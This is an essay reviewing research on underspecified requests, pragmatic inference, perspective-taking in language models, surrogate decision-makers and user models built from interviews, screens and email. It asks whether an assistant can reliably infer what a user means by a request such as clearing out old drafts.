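People omit details even when they have the full instruction in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers hired people to convey complete instructions through a chat interface, and the participants conveyed the whole instruction only 34% of the time. Any missing detail counted as a failure, including details that may not have mattered. But the task was easier than writing a real request, because participants did not have to remember or work out what they wanted.

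Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of real conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches for documents and writes long reports with citations. They then compared the first and last versions of 203 queries that the researchers had rewritten after reading an answer. In 176 of them, the last version contained something new. Of these 176 queries, 45% had originally lacked a limit on scope, such as a place or period, 37% had lacked a technical term, and 33% had lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. About a fifth had lacked more than one of these.

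Wen and colleagues selected queries that people had gone back to improve, so the percentages show what kinds of detail go missing, not how often users omit something. The percentages also come from just three people. Some of the added details may not have been known to users when they wrote the first query. A junior researcher might learn the right technical term from the first answer, or decide on a criterion only after seeing what there was to compare. Telling that researcher to be more specific in the first query would not have helped much.

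To measure the effect of such gaps, Wen and colleagues took questions from existing tests and removed or blurred one kind of detail at a time, for example by replacing the name of a class of drugs with "pain relievers". They gave both versions to three research agents and scored the answers against what the full question asked for. Losing a single scope limit or technical term significantly lowered the scores. For the two agents whose citations they could check, the citations supported the claims about as well as before. The agents thus produced properly sourced reports on a slightly different question, and a user who does not notice the difference will not learn what the query lacked.

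Users often spot it, as the 176 rewritten queries show. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) points out that missing details matter less to someone with a one-off request, who can keep trying until an answer is good enough, than to a software developer whose prompt has to work in many situations the developer never sees. Delegated tasks put ordinary users closer to the developer's position. The user with the folder gets one attempt at deleting the drafts, and someone who tells an assistant to "clear out old drafts after every release" is giving an instruction that will apply to folders that don't exist yet.

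*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) found that customers wrote less politely and less grammatically to chatbots than to human agents, but were about as informative and explicit. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, while scores for informativeness and explicitness differed by only 0.5%, which could easily be chance. Zhang and Yu illustrate the blunter style by shortening a polite request for help with a trip to "paris next month. flights hotels?", which drops the greeting but keeps the city, the month and both things the traveller needs.

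So people seem to drop courtesies before they drop content. However, the data are private, and the model that scores the messages can judge whether a request is clear but not whether it leaves out a promise that only the customer knows about. "Clear out the old drafts before Friday's release" would probably score well for explicitness even if it left out such a promise.

People in conversation unconsciously pick up their partner's words. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) reports that they do so at similar rates with language models and with humans, across eight languages. An earlier study had found a difference, which the newer one attributes to the incoherent replies of older bots. The models copy their users' wording more than people do, which could give users a false sense of agreement. For example, an assistant that answers "I'll clear out the old drafts" may be repeating the user's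 phrase but using it to mean different files.

### What an assistant can infer from silence

In the folder example, the assistant needs to know how much the user's silence about exceptions should reassure it. A small calculation shows how much depends on the user's habits. Suppose that in one such task out of ten there is a draft the user needs to keep for a reason that appears nowhere in the files. Let *m* be the probability that a user with such a reason mentions it, and assume that users without one never invent one. After a request that mentions no exception, the probability that there is one anyway is

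0.1(1 − *m*) / (0.1(1 − *m*) + 0.9).

If users mention such reasons 95% of the time, silence lowers the risk from 10% to about 0.6%, and an assistant could reasonably go ahead with most tasks. If they mention them half the time, the risk is still about 5%, which is high for an irreversible deletion. The 10% starting figure is made up, and none of the experiments measures *m* for delegated tasks. But the experiments give little reason to assume that *m* is close to 1, and it is probably lowest for conditions the user was not thinking about when writing the request.

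The second premise still holds for wants that show up somewhere else, such as in file dates or the colleague's thank-you email, but it fails when the request would have been the only evidence of the want and the user did not notice that anything was missing. In that case, the assistant cannot treat the omission as a sign that the files contain the answer, because the user never judged that they did.

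Wider access to the user's files would reduce the number of such cases, but it might also lead users to explain less, if Savitsky and colleagues are right that people take less care to be clear with those they feel close to. Warning users that their requests are ambiguous would not be enough either, because Keysar and Henly's speakers had that warning for every sentence they read and still overestimated how often listeners understood them.

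## Inferring meaning from an utterance and its setting

Even when a request is careless, an assistant has some evidence of what the user wants. It can use the user's words, the folder, the calendar and whatever else it can see. The argument's third premise is that the assistant can interpret this evidence reliably. The assistant may fail because it misinterprets the evidence, which a better model could fix. It may also fail because the evidence fits more than one intent, a problem that a better model would still have.

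### Grice's account of the listener

Grice held that listeners work out what speakers mean by assuming that they cooperate. Cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more, say what they believe to be true, stay relevant and put things clearly. If a remark taken literally would break one of these rules, the listener looks for something else the speaker could have meant. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, give the example of the remark "The kitchen is a bit warm". A guest in the same kitchen already knows that, so they look for the point of the remark and open a window.

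This reasoning depends on what the speaker could have said instead. A user who wanted to keep the old drafts somewhere else could have typed "archive the old drafts", which is just as short and much clearer, so "clear out" is some evidence that the user means deletion. But many people say "clear out" when they only mean to move things, and Grice's account provides no way to measure how strong the evidence is or to combine it with other facts, such as how full the disk is.

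### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, supplies that measure:

P(intent | words, context) ∝ P(intent) × P(words, context | intent)

The left side is the probability that the user has a certain intent, given the words and the context. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(intent), the *prior*, is how likely that intent was before the assistant saw this evidence. The last term, the *likelihood*, is how probable it is that a user with that intent would write these words in this setting. Grice's rules affect the likelihood because they describe how a cooperative speaker chooses words.

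Suppose the user wants the assistant either to delete the drafts or to archive them, and the odds of deletion start at 1 to 1. The user writes "clear out", which people who want deletion are twice as likely to write as people who want archiving, so the odds of deletion become 2 to 1. The assistant then sees that the disk is nearly full, which is also twice as likely if the user wants deletion. That doubles the odds to 4 to 1, so the probability of deletion is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

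These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how an assistant could go wrong. It might start from the wrong prior, for example by treating a folder of book drafts like a folder of temporary software files. It might also count the same clue twice. Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, among users with the same intent, a full disk doesn't affect the choice of words. If a low-space warning makes people write "clear out" regardless of what they plan to do with the files, 4 to 1 is too high. And if a particular user says "clear out" and "archive" interchangeably, the phrase is no evidence of which one they want.

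### The limit on accuracy

Evidence that is equally likely under both intents does not change the odds between them. The release is on Friday whether the user wants the drafts deleted or archived, so working out which Friday does not help the assistant choose between deleting and archiving. Likewise, if nothing in the folder reflects the promise to the colleague, reading every file carefully does not lower the risk of an unmentioned exception.

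If the probabilities are right, then out of 100 requests with the same evidence (the words "clear out" and a nearly full disk), about 80 come from users who want deletion and 20 from users who want archiving. An assistant that always chooses deletion will be right about 80 times. No one with only this evidence can expect to do better, because nothing in it distinguishes the 20 from the 80. Choosing archiving at random for a fifth of the requests would match the proportions but lower the expected accuracy to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

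A more capable model could still notice evidence that a weaker one overlooked. Suppose it finds that the user archived superseded files before each of the last three releases, a history that is eight times as likely if the user wants archiving now. The odds of deletion fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 8, and archiving becomes the better guess, with a probability of two-thirds. A defender of the argument can fairly say that "enough context" is supposed to correct guesses in this way. But the assistant is now less sure of its best guess than before, because the new evidence conflicts with the earlier evidence. Whether long personal records would bring such guesses close to certainty depends on how predictable people are.

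Some evidence helps an assistant judge how likely its guess is to be right without making its guesses more accurate overall. After reading "clear out", the assistant favours deletion and has a two-thirds chance of being right. Suppose the disk is nearly full for 40% of users who want deletion and 20% of those who want archiving. A nearly full disk raises the probability of deletion to 80%, and a disk with plenty of room lowers it to 60%. Deletion is the best guess either way, so checking the disk leaves overall accuracy at two-thirds. But the check helps the assistant identify which requests it is more likely to misread, and so where a question would be more useful.

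### Whose view of the folder?

Suppose another member of the team has saved two old drafts in a subfolder that the user has never opened. The assistant can see fourteen old drafts, but the user knows about only twelve. If the assistant takes "the old drafts" to mean all the drafts it can see, it will delete two files the user probably never had in mind. Wider access makes this kind of mistake more likely, because the assistant can see more things that the user does not know about.

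People make a similar mistake. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, seated 20 people opposite a "director" who told them how to rearrange objects in a rack of 16 slots. The director was really a member of the research team following a script, and some slots had backs that blocked his view. In one arrangement the listener could see three candles, but the smallest was in a blocked slot. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two he could see.

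Eye tracking showed that listeners looked at the blocked slot an average of 1.01 times when it held a possible match, such as the candle, and 0.65 times when it held something unrelated, such as a toy monkey. The possible match also delayed their final choice by almost a second and a half. In 23% of the trials with a possible match, they reached for the hidden object, and in most of those cases they picked it up and moved it. In a second experiment, 40 listeners put the hidden objects in the blocked slots themselves, so they knew what the director couldn't see. They still reached for those objects 20% of the time.

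Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners sometimes interpret words from their own point of view first, then correct themselves using what they know about the speaker. They thought this was a sensible shortcut because speakers usually fit their words to the listener and can point out mistakes. But an assistant that deletes files while the user is asleep cannot count on the user to correct it in time.

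Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, found that shared knowledge affects interpretation earlier than Keysar's result suggested. In one of their experiments, the hidden object was identical to one that both people knew about. The hidden object still interfered, but listeners were always more likely to look at the shared one. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Keysar's hidden candle was the smallest of the three and so fitted the words "small candle" better than the correct one did, whereas Hanna's two objects fitted the words equally well.

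Listeners may also look at an object without thinking it is the one the speaker meant. *What Do You Know?* (2019), a study of the brain's electrical responses during comprehension, presents evidence that listeners use common ground immediately, and suggests that attention alone might explain why they look at hidden objects. Attention is a less convincing explanation for why a listener would pick up the wrong candle.

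### Combining two points of view

Heller, Parisien and Stevenson proposed in 2016 that listeners use both points of view at once and give each a weight. Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller (2020), in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, write the model as a version of Bayes' rule:

P(object | words) ∝ (1 − α) × P(words | object, speaker's view) × P(object | speaker's view) + α × P(words | object, listener's view) × P(object | listener's view)

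Here α is the weight that listeners give to their own view. At α = 0 they consider only what the speaker can see, and at α = 1 they ignore the speaker's view.

In the candle example, suppose "the small candle" can only mean the smallest candle in view, and that each view contains only candles, all equally likely beforehand. The speaker sees two candles and the listener sees three, so the formula gives (1 − α)/2 for the correct candle and α/3 for the hidden one. If the listener weights the two views equally, the hidden candle has a 40% probability. In Hanna's experiment, the shared object fits the words from both points of view and the hidden one fits only from the listener's, so the shared object is more likely unless α is 1. With any weight between 0 and 1, therefore, hidden objects can interfere and shared knowledge still has an effect from the start.

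Ryskin and colleagues estimated the weights from an experiment in which 76 pairs took turns telling each other which picture to click on. Speakers used a size word, as in "the big banana", 98% of the time when both people could see a second banana of a different size, and 8% of the time when there was no second banana. When only the speaker could see the second banana, they used one 66% of the time. If *a* is the weight speakers give to their own view, then

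0.66 = 0.98*a* + 0.08(1 − *a*),

which gives *a* = 0.64. For listeners, a weight of 0.27 on their own view best matched their eye movements.

So speakers relied mostly on their own view, and listeners partly made up for this by relying mostly on the speaker's. Listeners also improved with practice, reducing the weight on their own view from 0.43 in the first half of the session to 0.20 in the second. The figures for listeners are less certain than those for speakers because they depend on the assumption that the share of looks an object gets equals the probability the listener assigns to it being the one the speaker meant. Ryskin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how the two are related.

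### Language models and implied meaning

By 2025, the better language models were close to people on some tests of implied meaning. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models with human readers and found that GPT-4o's interpretations closely matched theirs across three kinds of implied meaning, while smaller models did worse. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) found that adding an explanation of Grice's theory to the prompt raised the scores of every model tested and brought one, phi-4, up to human accuracy. A short explanation probably can't teach this skill from scratch, so the models seem to have already had some of it without always using it.

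In 2026, Cao and colleagues tested eight models in English and Mandarin Chinese, using questions about short situations written for the test and about dialogues from television comedies. On the English questions about written situations, Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97% and the older Llama-3.3-70B averaged 78%. Every model did worse on the longer television dialogues than on the written situations with the same types of question. Cao and colleagues also tested ten native speakers of each language on the television dialogues.

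| Correct answers on television dialogue, English / Chinese | Jokes | Irony | Meaning implied by breaking one of Grice's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66% / 67% | 85% / 90% | 79% / 91% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78% / 85% | 95% / 95% | 87% / 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% / 78% | 85% / 78% | 65% / 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27% / 10% | 48% / 35% | 47% / 23% |

Gemini-3.5-Flash did better than the native speakers in five of the six comparisons and was one point behind in the other. The best of the newer models has therefore closed the gap on this test, although others have not. Part of its lead on jokes may come from having seen the scripts in training, which would give it an advantage over a student who hadn't watched the episode. The "correct" ending was the show's original punchline, and Cao and colleagues kept the wording of the dialogue, although they changed the characters'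 names and shortened the scenes.

When the models were wrong, they took the words literally more often than people did. In the Chinese irony questions, 76% of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 15% of the native speakers' errors. The 76% figure combines all eight models, so it mostly describes the weaker ones, which made most of the mistakes. Asking models to think about the speaker's state of mind before answering reduced the share of errors that were literal, but slightly lowered Gemini-3.5-Flash's overall accuracy.

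Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, which compared 25 models with people in four languages. They studied "if" sentences, from which people often infer more than logically follows. Someone told "If the release slips, keep the drafts", for example, will probably assume that the drafts can go if the release is on time. Some models followed the logic perfectly but missed such inferences, which a user giving an assistant that instruction would probably consider a mistake. Others stuck to a single interpretation throughout.

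A model that answers every question on these tests correctly would still be wrong about one in five of the requests to "clear out" the drafts. The test writers chose situations in which the text points to one best answer, and they listed that answer among the options. Real requests come with no such list, and two users can write the same words in the same setting and want different things.

### Language models and the speaker's view

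Several recent studies have given models picture versions of Keysar's task. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four older OpenAI models in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*. In one set of trials, the strongest model, o3, chose correctly 97% of the time when no hidden object matched the description, but only 37% of the time when one did. The models showed similar patterns when the researchers replaced the pictures with text diagrams, so difficulty interpreting images was not the main problem.

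In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models without letting them reason step by step. On average, the models correctly said which blocks the director could see in 71% of cases, but they moved the right block in only 12% and the one hidden from the director in 78%. Gemini 3.0 Pro moved the right block in all 12 scenes, while seven of the others never did. When the models were first asked which blocks the director could see, the average for moving the right block rose to 59%. GPT-5.5 went from 0 to 10 correct out of 12, and Gemini-3.5-Flash from 0 to 12.

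Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* that the same kind of question can also make models do worse, so this may not be a simple failure to use knowledge they already have, with a simple remedy. They let models reason at a medium setting and showed them numbered blocks, with the largest hidden from the director. The director said "move the largest block", and the researchers asked the model which number it would move.

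| Model | Right block, no prior question | Hidden block, no prior question | Hidden block, after being asked what the director sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9% | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.6% | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.8% | 3.6% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.3% | 4.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 91.1% | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36.0% | 37.3% | 78.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
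| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 24.9% | 41.8% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 56.0% | 20.8% | 20.4% |

GPT-6 Astra, which Guo and colleagues tested only with the prior question, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies. Without that question, most of the GPT models chose the hidden block less often than Keysar's listeners reached for the hidden object, although those listeners had to react to speech within seconds. GPT-5.6 Luna often avoided the hidden block but still chose wrongly, picking the visible block with the largest number painted on it, apparently because it took "largest" to refer to the digits.

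The newest large models can take the speaker's view into account, but small changes in wording can stop several of them from doing so. GPT-5.5 never chose correctly in Zhang's version without a prior question, but was right 93% of the time in Guo's. The two studies used different pictures and wording and allowed different amounts of reasoning, so it is hard to say which difference caused the gap.

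Guo and colleagues think that the prior question changed how the models understood the request. After answering a question about the director's view, a model may take the next question, about which block "you" will move, to be about its own view. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning supports this. When it chose the hidden block after the prior question, it had usually noted that the director couldn't see that block. When the final question instead asked which number the director *wants* the model to move, six GPT models chose the hidden block less often, by 12 to 76 percentage points.

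The request was also ambiguous. People can refer to things they can't see, so "the largest block" could mean the largest block on the table, even if the director couldn't see it. When Guo and colleagues added a sentence saying that the director did not know about the hidden blocks and was referring only to visible ones, the GPT models in that test chose the hidden block in at most 8% of replies.

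A user who asks an assistant to get rid of the old drafts, without saying which ones, might mean the twelve they know about or every old draft in the folder, including the two in the subfolder. The assistant can work out which files the user has seen and still not know which set they meant.

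## Predicting wants from long acquaintance or detailed records

An assistant that had worked with a user for years might know which files they usually mean by "the old drafts". The fairest way to test the third premise, that an assistant can read a user's traces reliably, is with guessers who already know the person well. Some spouses have had decades to learn each other's tastes. Researchers have also begun giving language models hours of interviews or weeks of screenshots from one person and checking how well the models predict what that person says and does.

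### Two reference points for accuracy

A high accuracy score is weak evidence that someone knows what a particular person wants if most people want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, researchers asked patients which treatments they would want after a stroke, and asked each patient's surrogate, the person who would decide if the patient could not, to predict the answers. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed that they did would have been right slightly more often.

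A statistic called kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The surrogates also said "yes" 97.5% of the time, so the two would agree by chance in 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of cases. That gives a kappa of about 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across the study's four scenarios, raw agreement was 76.5%, but kappa never exceeded 0.18.

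Accuracy also depends on how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people change their minds within two weeks, even a guesser who knows them intimately will get some answers wrong. But when someone's choices vary unpredictably, a guesser who always predicts their usual choice can be right more often than the person's own first and second answers match.

### Relatives who choose for patients

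When patients are too ill to decide, doctors usually ask a relative to act as a surrogate and make the choice the patient would have made. To test how well relatives do this, researchers describe a situation, such as a coma with little hope of recovery, and ask the patient which treatments they would want. The relative separately predicts the patient's answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin.

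Later reviews found similar results. Spalding (2021) examined 25 studies in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making* and concluded that agreement was poor, but cautioned that the studies varied in quality. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) reported in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* that median accuracy was 71% in studies that included dementia or similar conditions, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. In one of those studies, wives predicted their husbands' choices with 74% accuracy and husbands predicted their wives' with 69%.

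A simple rule can predict a patient's treatment wishes as well as a relative can. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) used opinion research to write a rule that took no account of the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

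Although relatives knew the patient personally, they were no more accurate overall than a rule based on what most Americans want. They may still have known things that the rule missed, and been right about some unusual patients whom it got wrong but wrong about some typical ones whom it got right.

Some of the errors occur because patients change their minds. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that recorded patients' wishes more than once. In 10 of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. Asking more often gives more chances to catch a change, so these figures do not show how likely a patient is to change between any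 two dates. Some changes followed a hospital stay, distress or a new understanding of the illness. A relative who correctly remembers what the patient said last year may therefore be wrong about what the patient wants today.

End-of-life choices are a hard test of how well people can predict what a relative wants. Most people have never faced such a choice, and relatives rarely learn whether they guessed right, as they soon would with an everyday choice like what to have for dinner.

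### Partners who guess and partners who ask

Couples also have trouble predicting each other's everyday opinions. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether trying to see things from another person's point of view helps people understand that person. In one experiment, people predicted only slightly more of their partner's answers than of a stranger's, getting an average of 4.64 out of 21 opinion questions exactly right for their partner and 3.40 for a stranger. The paper also cites a 1987 study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted their spouse's preferences more accurately by assuming that the spouse agreed with them.

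The last experiment, with 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years, compared imagining a partner's point of view with asking about it. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some could use any method they liked, while others first spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

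| Preparation | Predictions exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| Any method they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asking about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Imagining the partner's day did not make people's predictions more accurate, and it made them significantly less accurate by one measure, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. Eyal and colleagues conclude that understanding someone better seems to require new information rather than more thought about what one already knows.

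Asking helped, but only with the statements the couple had discussed. The statements in the questionnaire were deliberately unrelated, so an answer about one gave no clue to the others. In ordinary life an answer often carries over. A user who says they archive old drafts probably wants to archive old cover designs too. Even people who asked about everything got fewer than half of the ratings exactly right. They had heard their partner's opinions in words and had to convert them to numbers, and they were off by 0.88 points on average.

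These gains seem to conflict with the 2006 review of surrogates, which found that earlier discussion did not make them more accurate. Some of the studies that Clayton and colleagues reviewed found a benefit, but in a sample of 2,750 couples, surrogates who had talked about end-of-life care predicted no better than others. According to research summarised in *I Wish I Knew*, such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. The results most likely differ because Eyal's couples asked the same questions a few minutes before answering them, whereas families talk in general terms about an illness that may take a different course years later.

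### Simulating a person from interviews and surveys

A language model can draw on far more detail about a person than most friends would remember. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected such detail from 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views, filled in surveys, and played games for real money. A model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study, then read each person's record and predicted their answers to General Social Survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers withheld those answers from the model and removed test questions that overlapped with the interview.

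| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, politics and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey together | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey, with a model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
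| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With the full record, Claude closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency, since (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67. Some researchers instead divide a model's accuracy by people's consistency, which would give 92% here. That figure can mislead, because guessing the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure without using any information about the person.

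The record did not help with the money games, in which players decided, for example, how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the full record missed by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.28 when predicting the sample's average choice for everyone. Unpredictable play does not fully explain these errors, because players were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between their choices in the two rounds. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's tendency to predict that people will maximise their earnings. They also suggest that what people say about their values in an interview may not show how they act when money is at stake.

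Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results from a similarly rich record. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The model then predicted the same people's responses in 19 new studies, on matters such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job. Near misses earned partial credit, so a prediction of 6 on a seven-point scale scored 0.833 if the true answer was 5. Predictions scored 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with demographic facts alone and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629.

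The full record helped the model tell people apart. Across participants, the average correlation between predicted and actual answers was weak in both cases, but it was higher with the full record (0.20) than with demographic facts (0.145).

An earlier test of the same people's digital twins looked more promising, with 72% accuracy on questions held back from the original survey. Peng and colleagues point out that this test had no comparison with demographic facts and used well-known questions and experiments that the model might have seen in training.

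Park and colleagues checked for the problem that Peng reported. Their simulations from the full record matched the person's own answers 73% of the time and matched the answers of a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time, so they were capturing something specific to the person. It is hard to say why the two studies' results differ, because they used different scoring and different records. One plausible reason is that an interview about someone's life and views is more relevant to their opinions on religion and family than a personality test is to whether they would share a particular article.

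In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) criticises a proposal to train models on patients' digital records to predict their treatment choices. If the records contain evidence of what the patient wanted, she argues, doctors can read it directly and in context. If they don't, the model can at best predict what similar people want, while sounding as if it knew the patient. She seems right about these two extremes, but much of the useful evidence lies between them. Park's interviews contained the answer to about one test question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no boss at work. A careful reader could make the same inference, but an assistant can make such inferences from thousands of messages that nobody has time to read.

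### Predicting from screens and email

An assistant would more often have records of what people do than survey answers about themselves. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used a month of phone screenshots from 20 people, about 1,800 hours in all. They trained a separate model for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the last. The model was given the person's latest 16 actions, searched its notes on earlier ones, and predicted the next eight. Each action covered about 15 seconds, so the predictions covered roughly the next two minutes.

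Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the person did. The personal models averaged 0.38. The best comparison model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, averaged 0.27 when given examples from the person's past but not trained on them. Only 17% of the personal models' predictions scored at least 0.5, the level at which a prediction is mostly right but may miss some details. That share was 26% among the tenth of predictions in which the models were most confident.

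More accurate predictions are probably possible, because the personal models were small and were still improving when the researchers ran out of budget. Predicting what a phone's owner will do next is also harder than interpreting a request, because the owner has not said what they are about to do. An assistant asked to clear out old drafts, for example, has far fewer possibilities to consider.

Long-term memory is useful to an assistant only if it improves predictions. When Shaikh and colleagues removed the search through earlier notes, the average for five of the users fell from 0.38 to 0.32, although the removal made almost no difference for two of the five.

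*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that writes general statements about a person, such as that they are annoyed by notifications from a particular website. Eighteen people gave it their last 200 emails and judged about 76% of the statements they checked to be true. A simpler version that processed each email with no memory of the others scored 74%, which was not significantly different. The full system scored 79% with five people whose screens it monitored for several days. Because the system chose what to write, it could raise its score with statements that are true of nearly everyone. For example, participants marked as correct a statement that the person values their privacy.

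The system's suggestions show more clearly what the record can add. From one participant's screen, it inferred who their roommate was, what they could afford and when they were moving, then drew up a schedule and found moving services. Another participant enjoyed planning trips, so the system offered a few honeymoon ideas and left the planning to them. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7.

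An assistant that is sometimes wrong could still be reliable if its confidence showed which statements were likely to be wrong. The system gave each statement a confidence level, which the researchers assessed using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. The email version scored 0.17. Giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18, so the individual confidence levels were little help in identifying which statements to doubt. The screen version scored 0.28, worse than the 0.17 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 79%. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which would lead an assistant to ask unnecessary questions more often than to make reckless guesses.

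### Routine wants and new situations

Detailed records work best when the new request resembles the old ones. In Shaikh's study, one of the two easiest people to predict used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. Their personal model scored 0.46, but Gemini scored 0.40 from their latest actions alone. When someone's routine is that strong, a model can predict their actions nearly as well from a few minutes of context as from a long record.

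Relatives also predict better when the situation is familiar. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, which summarises the 2006 review, surrogates correctly predicted the treatment patients would want 79% of the time for the patient's current health and 58% of the time for a scenario in which the patient had dementia. Patients may have been less sure of their own wishes about dementia because they had never experienced it.

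In the folder example, the three earlier releases are a good guide to what the user means by "clear out", as long as this release is like the others. But none of them involved a promise to a colleague, and the assistant has to judge for itself whether the situation is routine.

A correct prediction of what someone will do can also be a poor guide to what they want. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a habitual procrastinator, who may not want an assistant that helps them procrastinate. The user in the folder example left old drafts there for months. A model trained on that record might well predict that they would leave them for another month, but the user's request matters because it departs from that habit.

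So the third premise holds for many routine requests, where a wrong guess is often easy to correct. For unfamiliar requests, neither spouses who have known a person for years nor models with detailed records of that person have reliably predicted what they want much better than a guess based on what most people want.

### Misleading records and the cost of collecting more

An assistant can perform worse if it relies too heavily on stored preferences. In the email study, some models gave too much weight to one part of a person's life, such as a hobby or a recent purchase, and one participant said the emails in their account did not represent their life. Another participant's model misidentified a phishing email as one of the person's interests, with fairly high confidence. A fraudster who knew how such a system worked could plant false preferences.

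Preferences also go out of date. The email system gives each statement its own decay rate, so "User is eating ice cream" fades faster than "User is Ph.D. student". This helps with facts whose lifespan is predictable, but not with a lasting habit that has one exception. For example, an assistant that has stored "the user deletes superseded drafts" could be right for years and then delete a draft the user wanted to keep.

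An assistant that acts on a predicted habit can add to the apparent evidence for that habit. Suppose a user archives the drafts after three releases, and the assistant then does so after the next ten. The folder now shows thirteen cases of archiving, but the user chose only three. Unless the assistant records which actions were its own, it will become more certain of the habit without having learned anything new about the user.

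More data would fix some of these errors but would reduce privacy. Participants in the email study flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy, even though the system had a filter meant to prevent this. One participant was surprised that the system had named their friends. Of the five people who let the system watch their screens, one said they would never have installed it without knowing and trusting the researcher. Two sometimes forgot that it was running, and two wanted to keep using it after the study and thought of ways to give it more data.

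*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* recommends running such models on the user's own device or on infrastructure the user controls, as do Shaikh and colleagues. That limits who else can see the record, but the assistant can still infer things the user would rather it didn't. For example, one participant marked as correct the statement that they were unhappy with their job.

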